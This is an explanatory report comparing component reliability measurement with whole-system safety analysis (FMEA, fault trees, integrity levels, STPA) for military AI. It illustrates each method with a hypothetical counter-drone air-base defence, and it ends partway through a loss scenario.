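# Component reliability and system safety in military AI and autonomous systems

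## What reliability and safety mean, and how they differ

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide drones, identify objects in camera and radar data, and suggest targets to commanders. Before such a system enters service, engineers assess whether it is safe enough in two main ways. One is to measure the reliability of its parts, meaning how often they fail or err. The other is to look for threats to safety that arise from the way software, data, operators, commanders and institutions interact. Reliability and safety are different properties, and a system can have one without the other, although many engineers take the two words to mean much the same thing.

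Reliability is the probability that an item performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers often quote it as the mean time between failures. The definition specifies time and conditions because anything will break if it runs for long enough or in a harsh enough environment. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. In this sense, a component fails only when it does not meet a requirement that somebody has written down or at least assumed (Leveson 2011).

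That causes trouble for a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Nobody can write out a full rule for deciding whether an image shows a drone. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software products that contain machine learning, describes trained models as lacking any meaningful functional specification. Developers rely instead on accuracy, the share of correct answers on a set of test examples, and robustness, whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. The chapter classes both as measures of reliability and warns against offering either as proof of safety.

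Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of death, injury, environmental damage or loss of assets. It is a property of a whole system in its setting. A single component, such as a sensor or an interceptor, has its own failure rate, but whether its failures cause harm depends on what surrounds it. For military AI, the relevant system is sociotechnical, meaning that it includes the technology, its data and operators, the command structure and procedures the operators work under, and the institutions that buy and oversee the technology.

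Someone has to decide which risks are "unacceptable". The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, defines acceptable risk as risk that the designated authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, objects to leaving the decision to technical judgement and argues that the people exposed to a risk, or representatives they trust, should help decide whether it is tolerable. Leveson avoids the question by defining safety more strictly, as the absence of accidents. Few complex machines could meet that definition literally, and most standards and regulators can work only with the weaker wording about unacceptable risk.

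A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under some conditions. A mishap, the US military's word for an accident, is an unplanned event that causes a loss. The Department of the Air Force defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. In an example from the textbook chapter, a delivery robot that is moving too fast and has not recognised a pedestrian is in a hazardous state, even if the pedestrian steps aside.

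### Harm without failure, and failure without harm

Leveson's standard illustration is a pressure tank that stores flammable gas. Thickening the tank's walls makes it more reliable because it will burst less often. But if it does burst, it will do so at a higher pressure, and the explosion will be worse. A relief valve that lets gas out before the pressure climbs too far may protect people better, even on a tank with thinner walls.

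Engineers usually express risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose the thicker wall halves the yearly chance of a burst but triples the damage a burst does. Expected damage then rises by half, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the wall instead cut the chance to a tenth and still tripled the damage, expected damage would fall to 30 per cent of its old level. A stronger wall can therefore raise or lower the risk, and the failure rate alone is not enough to determine which.

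In the tank example something breaks, but accidents can also happen when every part is working. According to the explanation Leveson reports, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. Such noise was normal and expected. The programmers had been told that these signals would mean the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements.

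Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) describes a similar accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the water flow low. The reactor overheated, and a relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere. The computer and the valve both worked as designed, so a more reliable computer would have produced the same result. The remedy was to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, which required no better parts but did require someone to think about the sequence.

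A reliability engineer could legitimately say that the software in both cases did fail, because its requirements were wrong. But if "failure" includes every case in which a part met its specification and the outcome was bad, testing the part against its specification can no longer measure its failure rate, and the rate was attractive because such tests could measure it. Leveson keeps the narrow meaning of failure and calls these events component interaction accidents. She built an accident model, STAMP, and a hazard analysis method, STPA, on this idea.

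Even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. A chemical plant can make its product for years without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. The plant fulfils its mission but violates a constraint on how it may do so, and a count of production failures would not include the leak.

Unreliable components and people can also be compatible with safety. Engineers design fail-safe equipment so that a fault leaves it in a harmless state, which means it can break down often without injuring anyone. An operator who departs from the prescribed procedure is by definition unreliable, yet operators have prevented accidents by doing exactly that when the procedure did not fit the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, on Leveson's account, following the instructions contributed to the accident. The textbook chapter bases its whole approach to machine learning on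 the same possibility. It treats every trained model as a part that will sometimes be wrong, and focuses on what the rest of the system does when that happens. This shows that systems with error-prone parts can be safe, but not whether a particular safeguard works in combat and under time pressure.

The two disciplines diverged in their work on military hardware. Reliability engineering grew out of the spread of military electronics after the Second World War. It concentrated on reducing failure rates, with techniques such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part can fail and traces the effects upward through the system. The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, according to Leveson's white paper, and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. It could not explain ballistic missile accidents that way, because the missiles had no pilots. Four of the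 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one silo, the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that a crew might need to lower one again. The missile fell the last five feet and wrecked the silo. Another Atlas accident did result from the kind of failure that reliability engineers try to prevent, when a single fault in a hydraulic system dropped a 120-ton door and killed five people. But investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management, and waiting for accidents to reveal faults was too dangerous when the payload was nuclear. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962 and applied system safety to the Minuteman missile. Engineers also developed the fault tree for Minuteman, a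 diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The first edition of MIL-STD-882 followed in June 1969.

### Weapons and decision-support systems

The systems called "military AI" vary too much for a single judgment about their safety. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) groups them by what they do and argues that an objection to one group often does not apply to another.

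Weapons with autonomous functions contain software that finds, tracks or steers towards a target. Some use it only for the last stretch of flight, for instance when a drone has lost the link to its operator, while others operate without human control throughout an engagement. Software may also coordinate a swarm of munitions.

A decision-support system, by contrast, finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for people to approve. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. The first were hand-built decision trees, while newer ones learn from data. MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and uses trained models to detect and track objects in them. Palantir says it also alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Wood and colleagues note that critics worry about automation bias,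 people's tendency to go along with a machine's recommendations.

A mistaken classification inside an autonomous weapon can cause physical harm without any further human action. In a decision-support system, the same mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, so the hazard also depends on that person's workload, training and time to check. Equal classifier accuracy in the two systems would therefore be poor evidence that their risks are equal. The categories can also overlap, because one installation can recommend a target and then, once a person clicks to approve it, guide the weapon there.

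### What safety covers when a weapon is meant to destroy

A weapon's safety concerns harm outside its intended effect, whether to civilians, friendly forces, or the mission. Habli illustrates the distinction between intended and unintended harm with surgery, where an incision is a physical injury, but an intended one that the expected benefit may justify. Safety engineers deal with unintended harm and leave malicious harm to security engineers. By that reasoning, a missile that destroys the target its crew chose has not suffered a mishap, whether or not the war is justified.

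Official texts have reached this scope in stages. The foreword of the 2012 standard covers protecting personnel from accidental death and injury, and defence property from accidental damage, during the mission, but does not mention foreign civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 revision that added the risk of civilian harm. The policy behind the revision called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch. The revision defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations during hostilities. This definition does not require the harm to be accidental, so it includes deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted as a consequence of an attack. Such deaths do not fit neatly into a division between intended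 harm and accidents. Engineers can reduce their number, but hazard analysis cannot settle whether those that remain are acceptable, because that is a legal and moral judgement.

System safety counts the loss of a mission among the losses it tries to prevent, and for a weapon this goal conflicts with preventing the others. Leveson gives the example of the nuclear bomb, where the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make the bomb less likely to go off when its owners want it to. Some military systems may also have no harmless state to fail into. Operators of a nuclear power station can usually make it safer by shutting down the reactor, but pilots in mid-air have no such option. Soldiers under attack are closer to the pilots, because a weapon that stops working may spare a bystander but leave the soldiers exposed.

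This report uses "safety" in the older engineering sense, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. People in the AI industry usually mean something else by "AI safety". Researchers there often use the phrase for alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Others, as Habli observes, extend it to discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. He takes those harms seriously but keeps to the engineering sense. Alignment would not have prevented the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, because its software followed its programmers' instructions exactly.

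### A counter-drone defence

A hypothetical system illustrates these terms. An air base that expects attacks by small drones has installed a defence with five components. A radar detects and tracks objects in the air. A camera points at each one, and a classifier, a learned component, labels the image as a hostile drone, a friendly aircraft or something harmless such as a bird. Fusion software combines the radar track with the label and presents the result, with a recommendation, to an operator, who approves or refuses an engagement. If the operator approves, an interceptor flies at the object and destroys it.

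The hazard is an engagement of a friendly aircraft. The mishap would be the loss of that aircraft and perhaps its crew, which does not always follow because an interceptor can miss. Each component has a specification and an error rate that its maker could measure on a test range. The sociotechnical system also includes the images used to train the classifier, the operator's rules for firing, how the base learns which friendly aircraft are due, and the office that bought the equipment and decides when to update it.

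## The case for measuring components

The air base needs to know whether its counter-drone defence is safe before it loses an aircraft. Accidents involving a whole system are rare and costly, and a new system has no accident record. Its parts are easier to study. A manufacturer can run 50 radars on test benches for months, count the breakdowns and state a failure rate, and a buyer who doubts the figure can repeat the test. Reliability engineers defend their approach mainly on the ground that people outside the company can test a stated failure rate and show that it is wrong.

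Buyers can also write a reliability figure into a contract. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the US military's handbook on designing reliable electronics, includes a template for the reliability section of a request for bids, along with sections on acceptance tests and warranties. In one of its worked examples, a buyer inspects 30 parts at random from each large batch and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. If 5 per cent of the parts in a batch are defective, the buyer will accept it about 81 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a batch with 20 per cent defective parts would pass only about 4 per cent of the time. Buyer and seller can work out both risks before they sign, and agree on a larger sample if they find those risks unacceptable.

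Engineers credit methods of this kind with making hardware far more dependable. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, write that safety engineering significantly reduced accidents and failures in aerospace and medical devices. They give no figures, and their claim covers all of safety engineering, including methods that do not count failures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from measuring components. Aalund and Paglioni (2025), in *Systems Engineering Approach to DfR* (design for reliability), object to judging a product one component at a time, but they still call highly reliable components essential.

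### Failure rates and how they combine

Reliability calculations usually start from a constant failure rate, which means that an item that has worked for 500 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Under that assumption, the probability that an item works without failure for a time t is

R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures, the total operating time divided by the number of failures. For a radar with an MTBF of 1,000 hours and a mission of 10 hours, R = exp(−0.01) = 0.990, so the radar has a 1 per cent chance of failing during the mission. It is easy to misread the MTBF as a service life. In fact only about 37 per cent of items last as long as their MTBF, because exp(−1) = 0.368. The military handbook gives the example of an airborne fire-control system with a mean time to failure of 10 hours, which has only a 74 per cent chance of getting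 through a three-hour mission.

Few items keep the same failure rate all their lives. Engineers draw the rate over time as a "bathtub curve", which is high at first while manufacturing defects show up, stays flat for a long period, and then climbs as parts wear out. The formula fits the flat stretch. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, justifies its frequent use on the ground that most components and systems spend most of their lives in that stretch. Manufacturers can get past the early stretch before delivery by running new equipment under realistic stress and removing whatever breaks.

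A designer with no test data can look up typical failure rates in published tables, but these can be badly wrong. The National Academies trace the history of one such collection, MIL-HDBK-217, whose 1965 edition gave a single rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every monolithic integrated circuit. When engineers later extrapolated a model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds, far shorter than the chips lasted in use. The error was arguably easier to detect because the prediction was a number, and a general assurance of quality would have been harder to refute.

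Components are in series when the system needs all of them. If their failures are independent, the system's reliability is the product of theirs. The counter-drone defence needs its radar, camera, classifier, fusion software and interceptor. Suppose the equipment for each has an MTBF of 1,000 hours. The chance that all five keep working through a 10-hour watch is 0.990 to the fifth power, or 0.951. Reliability falls quickly as more parts are added. The military handbook gives an example of a system with 400 parts, each 99 per cent reliable over some period. The system's reliability is 0.018, which means that 982 out of 1,000 such systems would fail.

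The figure of 0.951 covers only breakdowns. In an engagement, the classifier may also fail to recognise the drone, and the interceptor may miss. If the classifier recognises 95 per cent of drones, the operator approves the engagement, and the interceptor hits 90 per cent of its targets, the chance of destroying a drone that arrives at the end of the watch is 0.951 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.81. The interceptor's hit rate is the lowest of the three factors, so a buyer with money for one improvement might look there first.

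Components are in parallel when any one of them is enough, so the system fails only if they all fail. If two radars each have a 0.01 chance of failing during a watch, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the pair's reliability is 0.9999. This redundancy lets engineers build a very reliable system from ordinary parts.

But two radars of the same model may fail together because of a manufacturing flaw, a maintenance mistake or a sandstorm. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The most common way to allow for it, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures affects all the similar components at once. Suppose the share is 5 per cent. Common causes then disable both radars with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and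 independent failures add (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, roughly six times the figure for independent radars. A third identical radar would hardly help, because the 0.0005 would remain. The handbook gives an example with three components that each fail once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. If 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, the figure is about one in 100,000.

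### One row of an FMEA

These sums take the list of possible failures as given. Engineers compile the list with FMEA, which they have used on the space shuttle and on US nuclear power plants. As Rismani and colleagues describe the method, the team lists what each part has to do, how it could fail to do it, what would follow, what could cause the failure and what controls would reveal it. The team then scores severity, likelihood of occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three into a risk priority number. By the usual convention a fault that nobody would notice gets a detection score of 10. (Rismani and colleagues describe that scale the other way round, but then an easily noticed fault would rank as the greater risk.)

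In the row for the counter-drone camera, the function is to give the classifier a sharp image of whatever the radar is tracking. One failure mode is a blurred image. The possible effect is that the classifier mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile drone, so the team scores severity at 9. The cause is condensation on the lens after a cold night, which happens occasionally, so occurrence gets a 4. The only control is an operator who might notice the blur on a small screen, so detection gets a 6. The risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 6 = 216. A heated lens cover might cut the occurrence score to 2 and the total to 108. A sharpness check that withholds the label from any blurred image might instead cut the detection score to 2 and the total to 72. Based on these scores, the team would choose the sharpness check.

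The scores are judgements, and multiplying them implies more precision than they have. A fault with severity 3, occurrence 9 and detection 8 also comes to 216, but few people would consider a frequent nuisance as urgent as an attack on a friendly aircraft. Teams can deal with this by reviewing every high-severity row, whatever its total. Filling in the rows has a more lasting benefit, because someone has to think about problems such as condensation before the system is used in the cold.

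### A fault tree for firing at a friendly aircraft

An FMEA works forward from one part at a time and can miss harm that requires several faults at once. A fault tree works backward from the harm. The first one, for Minuteman, came from Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962, according to the reliability specialist Marvin Rausand (2005). The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and keeps working down through its immediate causes. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them must occur. A small tree for the air base could look like this:

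- The defence fires at a friendly aircraft (AND gate)
  - The system recommends firing at it (OR gate)
    - C: the classifier labels the aircraft a hostile drone
    - F: the fusion software attaches another object's hostile label to the aircraft's track
  - The operator approves (OR gate)
    - L: the list of expected flights omits the aircraft
    - O: the operator approves without checking the list

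A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that produces the top event. This tree has four: C with L, C with O, F with L, and F with O. Each contains two events, so no single fault in the tree can cause the accident alone. The interceptor does not appear in the tree because analysts follow what NASA calls the "No Miracles Rule". They assume that a part works normally if its normal working lets the accident sequence continue, so they cannot count on the interceptor failing in time to save the aircraft.

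Suppose that for each friendly flight past the base C has a probability of 0.02, F 0.001, L 0.01 and O 0.05. The probability of each cut set is the product of its events, and the sum over all four is close to the probability of the top event:

| Cut set | Probability per flight |
|---|---|
| C and O | 0.001 |
| C and L | 0.0002 |
| F and O | 0.00005 |
| F and L | 0.00001 |
| Total | 0.00126 |

With 500 friendly flights a year, the base would fire at one of them about every 19 months. No commander would accept that rate, which is hard to see from the component figures alone. The table also shows where to spend money. Halving the operator's lapses would cut the total by about 42 per cent, while halving the fusion software's errors would cut it by about 2 per cent. NASA reports that analysts have used such rankings to reduce the resources spent on a system by as much as 40 per cent without making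 the top event more likely. These calculations assume that the operator's lapse is independent of the classifier's mistake, which is doubtful if the operator fails to check because the screen shows a confident label.

The same equipment produces a different tree when the top event changes. If the top event is a hostile drone getting through, nearly every gate becomes an OR gate, because a dead radar, a missed classification, an operator's refusal or a stray interceptor is enough on its own to cause it. NASA illustrates the contrast with two valves in a pipe. Either valve can block the flow by sticking shut, but unwanted flow occurs only if both let liquid pass. Requiring a second operator's approval would therefore make attacks on friendly aircraft rarer and missed drones more common.

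An FMEA and a fault tree cover some of the same faults, but NASA advises against building the tree by joining FMEA rows, because the rows do not record how the causes combine. An FMEA is still useful for checking a finished tree. Neither method guarantees a complete list of faults. A fault tree contains only the faults that its analyst considered realistic, and NASA notes that analysts generally leave out unexpected wrong actions by operators, because nobody can put bounds on what those actions might be.

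### Integrity levels and risk thresholds

If the calculated risk is too high, engineers can add a safety function, an action that brings the system to a safer state. For the air base, this could be a cut-off that turns the interceptor away when it picks up a friendly identification signal. The international standard IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL). It has two sets of SIL bands, one for functions needed no more than once a year and one for functions in frequent or continuous use.

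| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level applies to the safety function, not the whole system. A SIL 2 cut-off would not make the counter-drone defence a "SIL 2 system", and the cut-off's rating would give no information about the classifier. The bands are also limited to random hardware failures. Software does not fail at random in this sense, so the standard instead prescribes more demanding software development methods at each higher level.

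Even at the weak end of its band, a SIL 2 cut-off would fail only once in 100 times. If it failed independently of everything else in the tree, it would reduce attacks on friendly aircraft from one every 19 months to about one every 159 years. Whether that is good enough depends on a threshold that engineers have no special authority to set. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces such thresholds to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than about one chance in 10,000 of death per year. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, leaving the public and its representatives to decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military AI should have to meet established thresholds of this kind, but note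 that governments have yet to agree on any for AI.

Starr's figure shows how a public limit can become a requirement for a component. Suppose that 60 pilots share the 500 flights equally, each flying alone, and that every attack kills the pilot. The cut-off then lowers each pilot's yearly risk of death from the base's own defence from about one in 100 to about one in 10,000, roughly Starr's limit. Starr was writing about nuclear power, and a government might well choose a different limit for aircrew in wartime. It could then work back through the tree to find what the cut-off, the classifier and the flight list would each have to achieve. A demand for stricter thresholds therefore depends on someone having measured the components.

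### Error rates for learned components

A trained classifier's errors depend on what is in the image. The classifier does not wear out, and it normally gives the same answer for the same image. Engineers therefore count errors per object instead of failures per hour, and they use several measures because a missed drone and a false alarm have different consequences.

Suppose the maker tests the classifier on 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile drones and 900 are friendly aircraft or birds. It recognises 95 of the drones and mislabels 18 of the other objects as drones. The last column of the table shows how the same classifier would perform on traffic at the base, where only 10 objects in 1,000 are hostile drones.

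| Measure | Meaning | On the test range | At the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Recall | Share of real drones that it labels as drones | 95% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of other objects that it labels as drones | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | Share of its drone labels that are right | 84% | 32% |

Accuracy is slightly higher at the base, yet two out of three drone labels there are wrong because drones are scarcer. A program that never reported a drone would be 99 per cent accurate there. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful for safety calculations. Recall is the 0.95 used to calculate the chance of destroying a drone, and the false-alarm rate is the 0.02 used for event C in the fault tree. The false-alarm rate can also be converted into a frequency. If 60 harmless objects an hour cross the camera's view, a rate of 2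 per cent means a false alarm about every 50 minutes.

Using 0.02 for event C assumes that the classifier confuses friendly aircraft with drones as often as it confuses birds with them. If only 100 of the 900 harmless objects were aircraft and all 18 false alarms came from those, the rate for aircraft would be 18 per cent, and the total in the fault tree would be nearly nine times as high. Engineers can guard against this by reporting results separately for each kind of object. They also have to set the confidence score at which the classifier reports a drone. Lowering it raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, so fewer drones get through but more friendly aircraft are at risk.

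Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes applying reliability methods to neural networks in much the same way. Engineers would divide the inputs into ranges, run the network many times in each, and record a failure probability with its uncertainty for use in a conventional risk model. Software is faster to test, because a computer can process a million images in less time than a bench needs to wear out one motor. The proposal is a table without measurements, so it shows how the method would work but not how well. Valiaveedu also expects trouble with rare and novel situations that the data barely cover. As one answer, he discusses running a simpler, rule-based system alongside the network and switching to it when the risk rises. The interceptor's cut-off follows similar reasoning, since engineers can rate a simple safety function even when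 they cannot rate the network.

### What the calculations assume

All of these figures depend on a known specification, because a test can count failures only if somebody has defined failure. A radar's specification may state the range at which it must detect an object of a given size. A classifier's specification is the set of labels that people attached to the test images. If those people mislabelled a type of aircraft or left it out, the error rate will not reflect the problem.

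For component measurements to predict performance, the tests also have to resemble the operating environment, and that environment has to stay stable. Suppose the classifier's recall is 99 per cent for drones within one kilometre, 95 per cent between one and two kilometres, and 80 per cent beyond that. If 20 per cent of drones appear in the nearest band, 50 per cent in the middle one and 30 per cent in the farthest, overall recall is about 91 per cent. If the enemy switches to faster drones, and the defence has to classify 70 per cent of them in the farthest band and only 10 per cent in the nearest, recall falls to about 85 per cent, even though the software has not changed. An engineer who has results for each band can recalculate overall recall within minutes. Recall for a drone of a wholly new shape is harder to estimate, because no band contains results for it.

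Practitioners' guidance differs most on the assumption of independence. *MIL-HDBK-338B* describes it as usually justified "for most practical purposes", while NASA cautions that ignoring common causes can lead analysts to underestimate the risk significantly. Aalund and Paglioni point out that software shared by several products can spread one flaw to all of them. The problem is acute for learned components. Two cameras that feed two copies of the same classifier protect the base against a broken camera, but both copies will tend to misjudge the same unfamiliar drone. If each misses 5 per cent of drones, a buyer who multiplied the two figures would expect the pair to miss 0.25 per cent, but the true figure could be close to 5. Valiaveedu therefore recommends treating AI as a dependent source of failure.

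A reliability engineer would reply that each assumption can be inspected, and that the calculation can show how much the result depends on it. Where the share of common-cause failures is uncertain, NASA recommends varying it to see how the result changes. For the two radars, a share of 1 per cent gives a failure probability of about 0.0002, and 20 per cent gives about 0.002. A base that could tolerate losing both radars in one watch out of 500 would not need a more precise estimate of the share. If it could tolerate only one in 2,000, it would have to measure the share or buy a second radar of a different design.

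## The case for analysing the whole system

The fault tree for the air base multiplies probabilities that engineers measured on separate parts. According to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), such a calculation is sound only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not influence one another through feedback loops, and if an analyst can study their interactions two at a time. These conditions hold for an aircraft's weight, which anyone can find by weighing the parts and adding up the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting the conditions, but argue that systems full of software do not.

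After weeks of correct labels from the classifier, an operator at the air base may check the flight list less often, so the rate of operator lapses depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the maker then retrains the classifier on images from engagements that operators approved, its future accuracy also depends on their lapses. A calculation that treats the classifier's error rate and the operators' lapse rate as fixed and independent will soon be out of date.

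Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call safety an emergent property, one that arises from the way a system's parts fit together. Designers cannot make a system safe just by combining good parts. They have to decide which states the system must never enter, then control both the parts and their interactions to prevent those states.

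Analysing the whole system can lead to a different remedy, as it did for a flight simulator at the University of Graz. The simulator's rudder pedals kept breaking, although they were the same production parts that survive in the real aircraft. Its software left out the slight downward pitch of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, and without that cue they braked longer and harder than they needed to. According to Leveson and Thomas, the best solution was to correct the software, whereas someone looking only at the pedals might have bought stronger ones or retrained the pilots.

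### Safety as a control problem

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) describes accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller is a person, program or organisation that issues commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about what is happening in it. A household thermostat, for example, switches a heater on and off and gets feedback from a thermometer.

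Every controller also needs a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. In a person this is a mental model, while in a program it may be only a few stored values. The controller chooses its commands by applying a decision rule to this model, so a wrong model can produce a harmful command even when the rule is good. For example, if somebody puts a lamp next to the thermometer, the thermostat will register a warm room and leave the heater off while the pipes freeze, even though the thermostat, thermometer and heater all work.

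Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) redraws the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in this form, with the computer's process model changing to "on the ground" too early. People and software can also have conflicting models of the same process. Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software still registered it as airborne and blocked reverse thrust. The pilots thought reverse thrust was coming on and raised engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards.

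In STAMP, control includes mechanical interlocks and maintenance procedures, as well as training, law, insurance and workplace culture. Controllers are arranged in a hierarchy, in which each level sets limits on the level below and receives reports from it. An arrow between two levels shows only that a channel for commands exists, whether or not anyone obeys them. The model still includes component failures, as one way control can break down.

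The hierarchy can also weaken over time, as deadlines and budgets push people closer to the limits. Leveson and colleagues modelled these pressures in NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. In their simulation, trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. The result depends on the model's assumptions about rework, but nobody could have identified the problem from a rocket engine's failure rate.

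### Losses and hazards at the air base

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns this model into a procedure with four steps. The team begins by agreeing which losses it wants to prevent. For the counter-drone defence, the list might be:

- L-1: death or injury of friendly personnel or civilians
- L-2: loss of a friendly aircraft
- L-3: damage that stops the base from operating

The team then names the hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses in the worst circumstances:

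- H-1: the defence engages a friendly aircraft (L-1, L-2)
- H-2: a hostile drone comes within striking distance of the base unopposed (L-1, L-3)
- H-3: an interceptor comes down in an inhabited area (L-1)

The list of hazards does not include "the classifier makes a mistake" because that is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that teams that start with causes inside components tend to overlook other ways the same hazard can arise. They also limit hazards to conditions that designers or operators can influence. The base cannot stop an enemy from launching drones, but it can influence whether they arrive unopposed.

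The team restates each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the defence must not engage a friendly aircraft". These constraints are obvious, but the team can trace every later finding back to them. The hazard list also puts H-1 and H-2 in the same analysis, whereas each would need its own fault tree.

### The control structure

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and who reports to whom. The table gives this information for the air base, starting with the institutions.

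| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement office | Writes the specification and pays for software updates | Test results, incident reports |
| Base commander | Sets the firing rules; grants and withdraws permission to fire | Engagement logs |
| Training unit | Drills and certifies operators | Exercise scores |
| Airspace office | Issues the flight list and the identification codes | Flight plans from friendly units |
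| Operator | Approves, refuses or aborts an engagement | The display |
| Fusion software | Recommends engagements and directs the interceptor | Radar track, classifier's label, identification signal |

Friendly aircraft transmit identification codes, which the airspace office changes regularly so that an enemy cannot copy them. The fusion software compares each code with a stored list and does not recommend firing if it finds a match.

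The classifier has no row in the table because it issues no commands. It supplies feedback to the fusion software and, through the display, to the operator. Its 95 per cent recall therefore measures one of several information channels, and the effect of a wrong label depends on what other information the software and the operator have.

Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the structure can expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. This structure has at least two flaws. The training unit sees exercise scores but no engagement logs, so it may keep training operators against last year's drones. The airspace office hears from the units that fly but gets no confirmation that the fusion software has received the codes.

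### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to ask how each command could lead to a hazard. STPA lists four possibilities: a controller can fail to give a command needed for safety, give one that causes a hazard, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or stop it too soon.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The operator does not approve an engagement while a hostile drone is approaching and within the interceptor's reach | H-2 |
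| Given | The operator approves an engagement while the object on the display is a friendly aircraft | H-1 |
| Mistimed or out of order | The airspace office brings new codes into use before the fusion software has them | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The commander leaves permission to fire in force after a raid has ended and friendly flights have resumed | H-1 |

Each row must state the circumstances, because approving an engagement is the operator's job and is unsafe only in some situations. The row must describe the real situation rather than what the controller believes, because mistaken beliefs are causes, which the fourth step covers. Duration matters only for commands that stay in force, so the example uses the commander's permission to fire rather than an approval, which is a single act.

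In STPA, analysts assign no probabilities to these rows and consider only whether a command could be hazardous. They keep a row even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method for this reason, and they describe the four types as provably complete. The table can still be incomplete, because a team may fail to imagine the circumstances in which a command becomes dangerous.

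### An accident in which every part works

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. This step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

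Some scenarios for the air base involve a fault that the FMEA already lists, such as condensation blurring the camera's image. The following scenario involves no component fault.

Both sides in the conflict fly the same commercial model of small drone. The classifier's training images label that model as hostile, and the specification relies on identification codes to protect friendly drones. At midnight the airspace office changes the codes and sends the new list to the flying units and to the contractor that maintains the fusion software. The software's next scheduled update is three days away, so when a friendly drone returns to base at two in the morning, it transmits a code that the software does not yet have.

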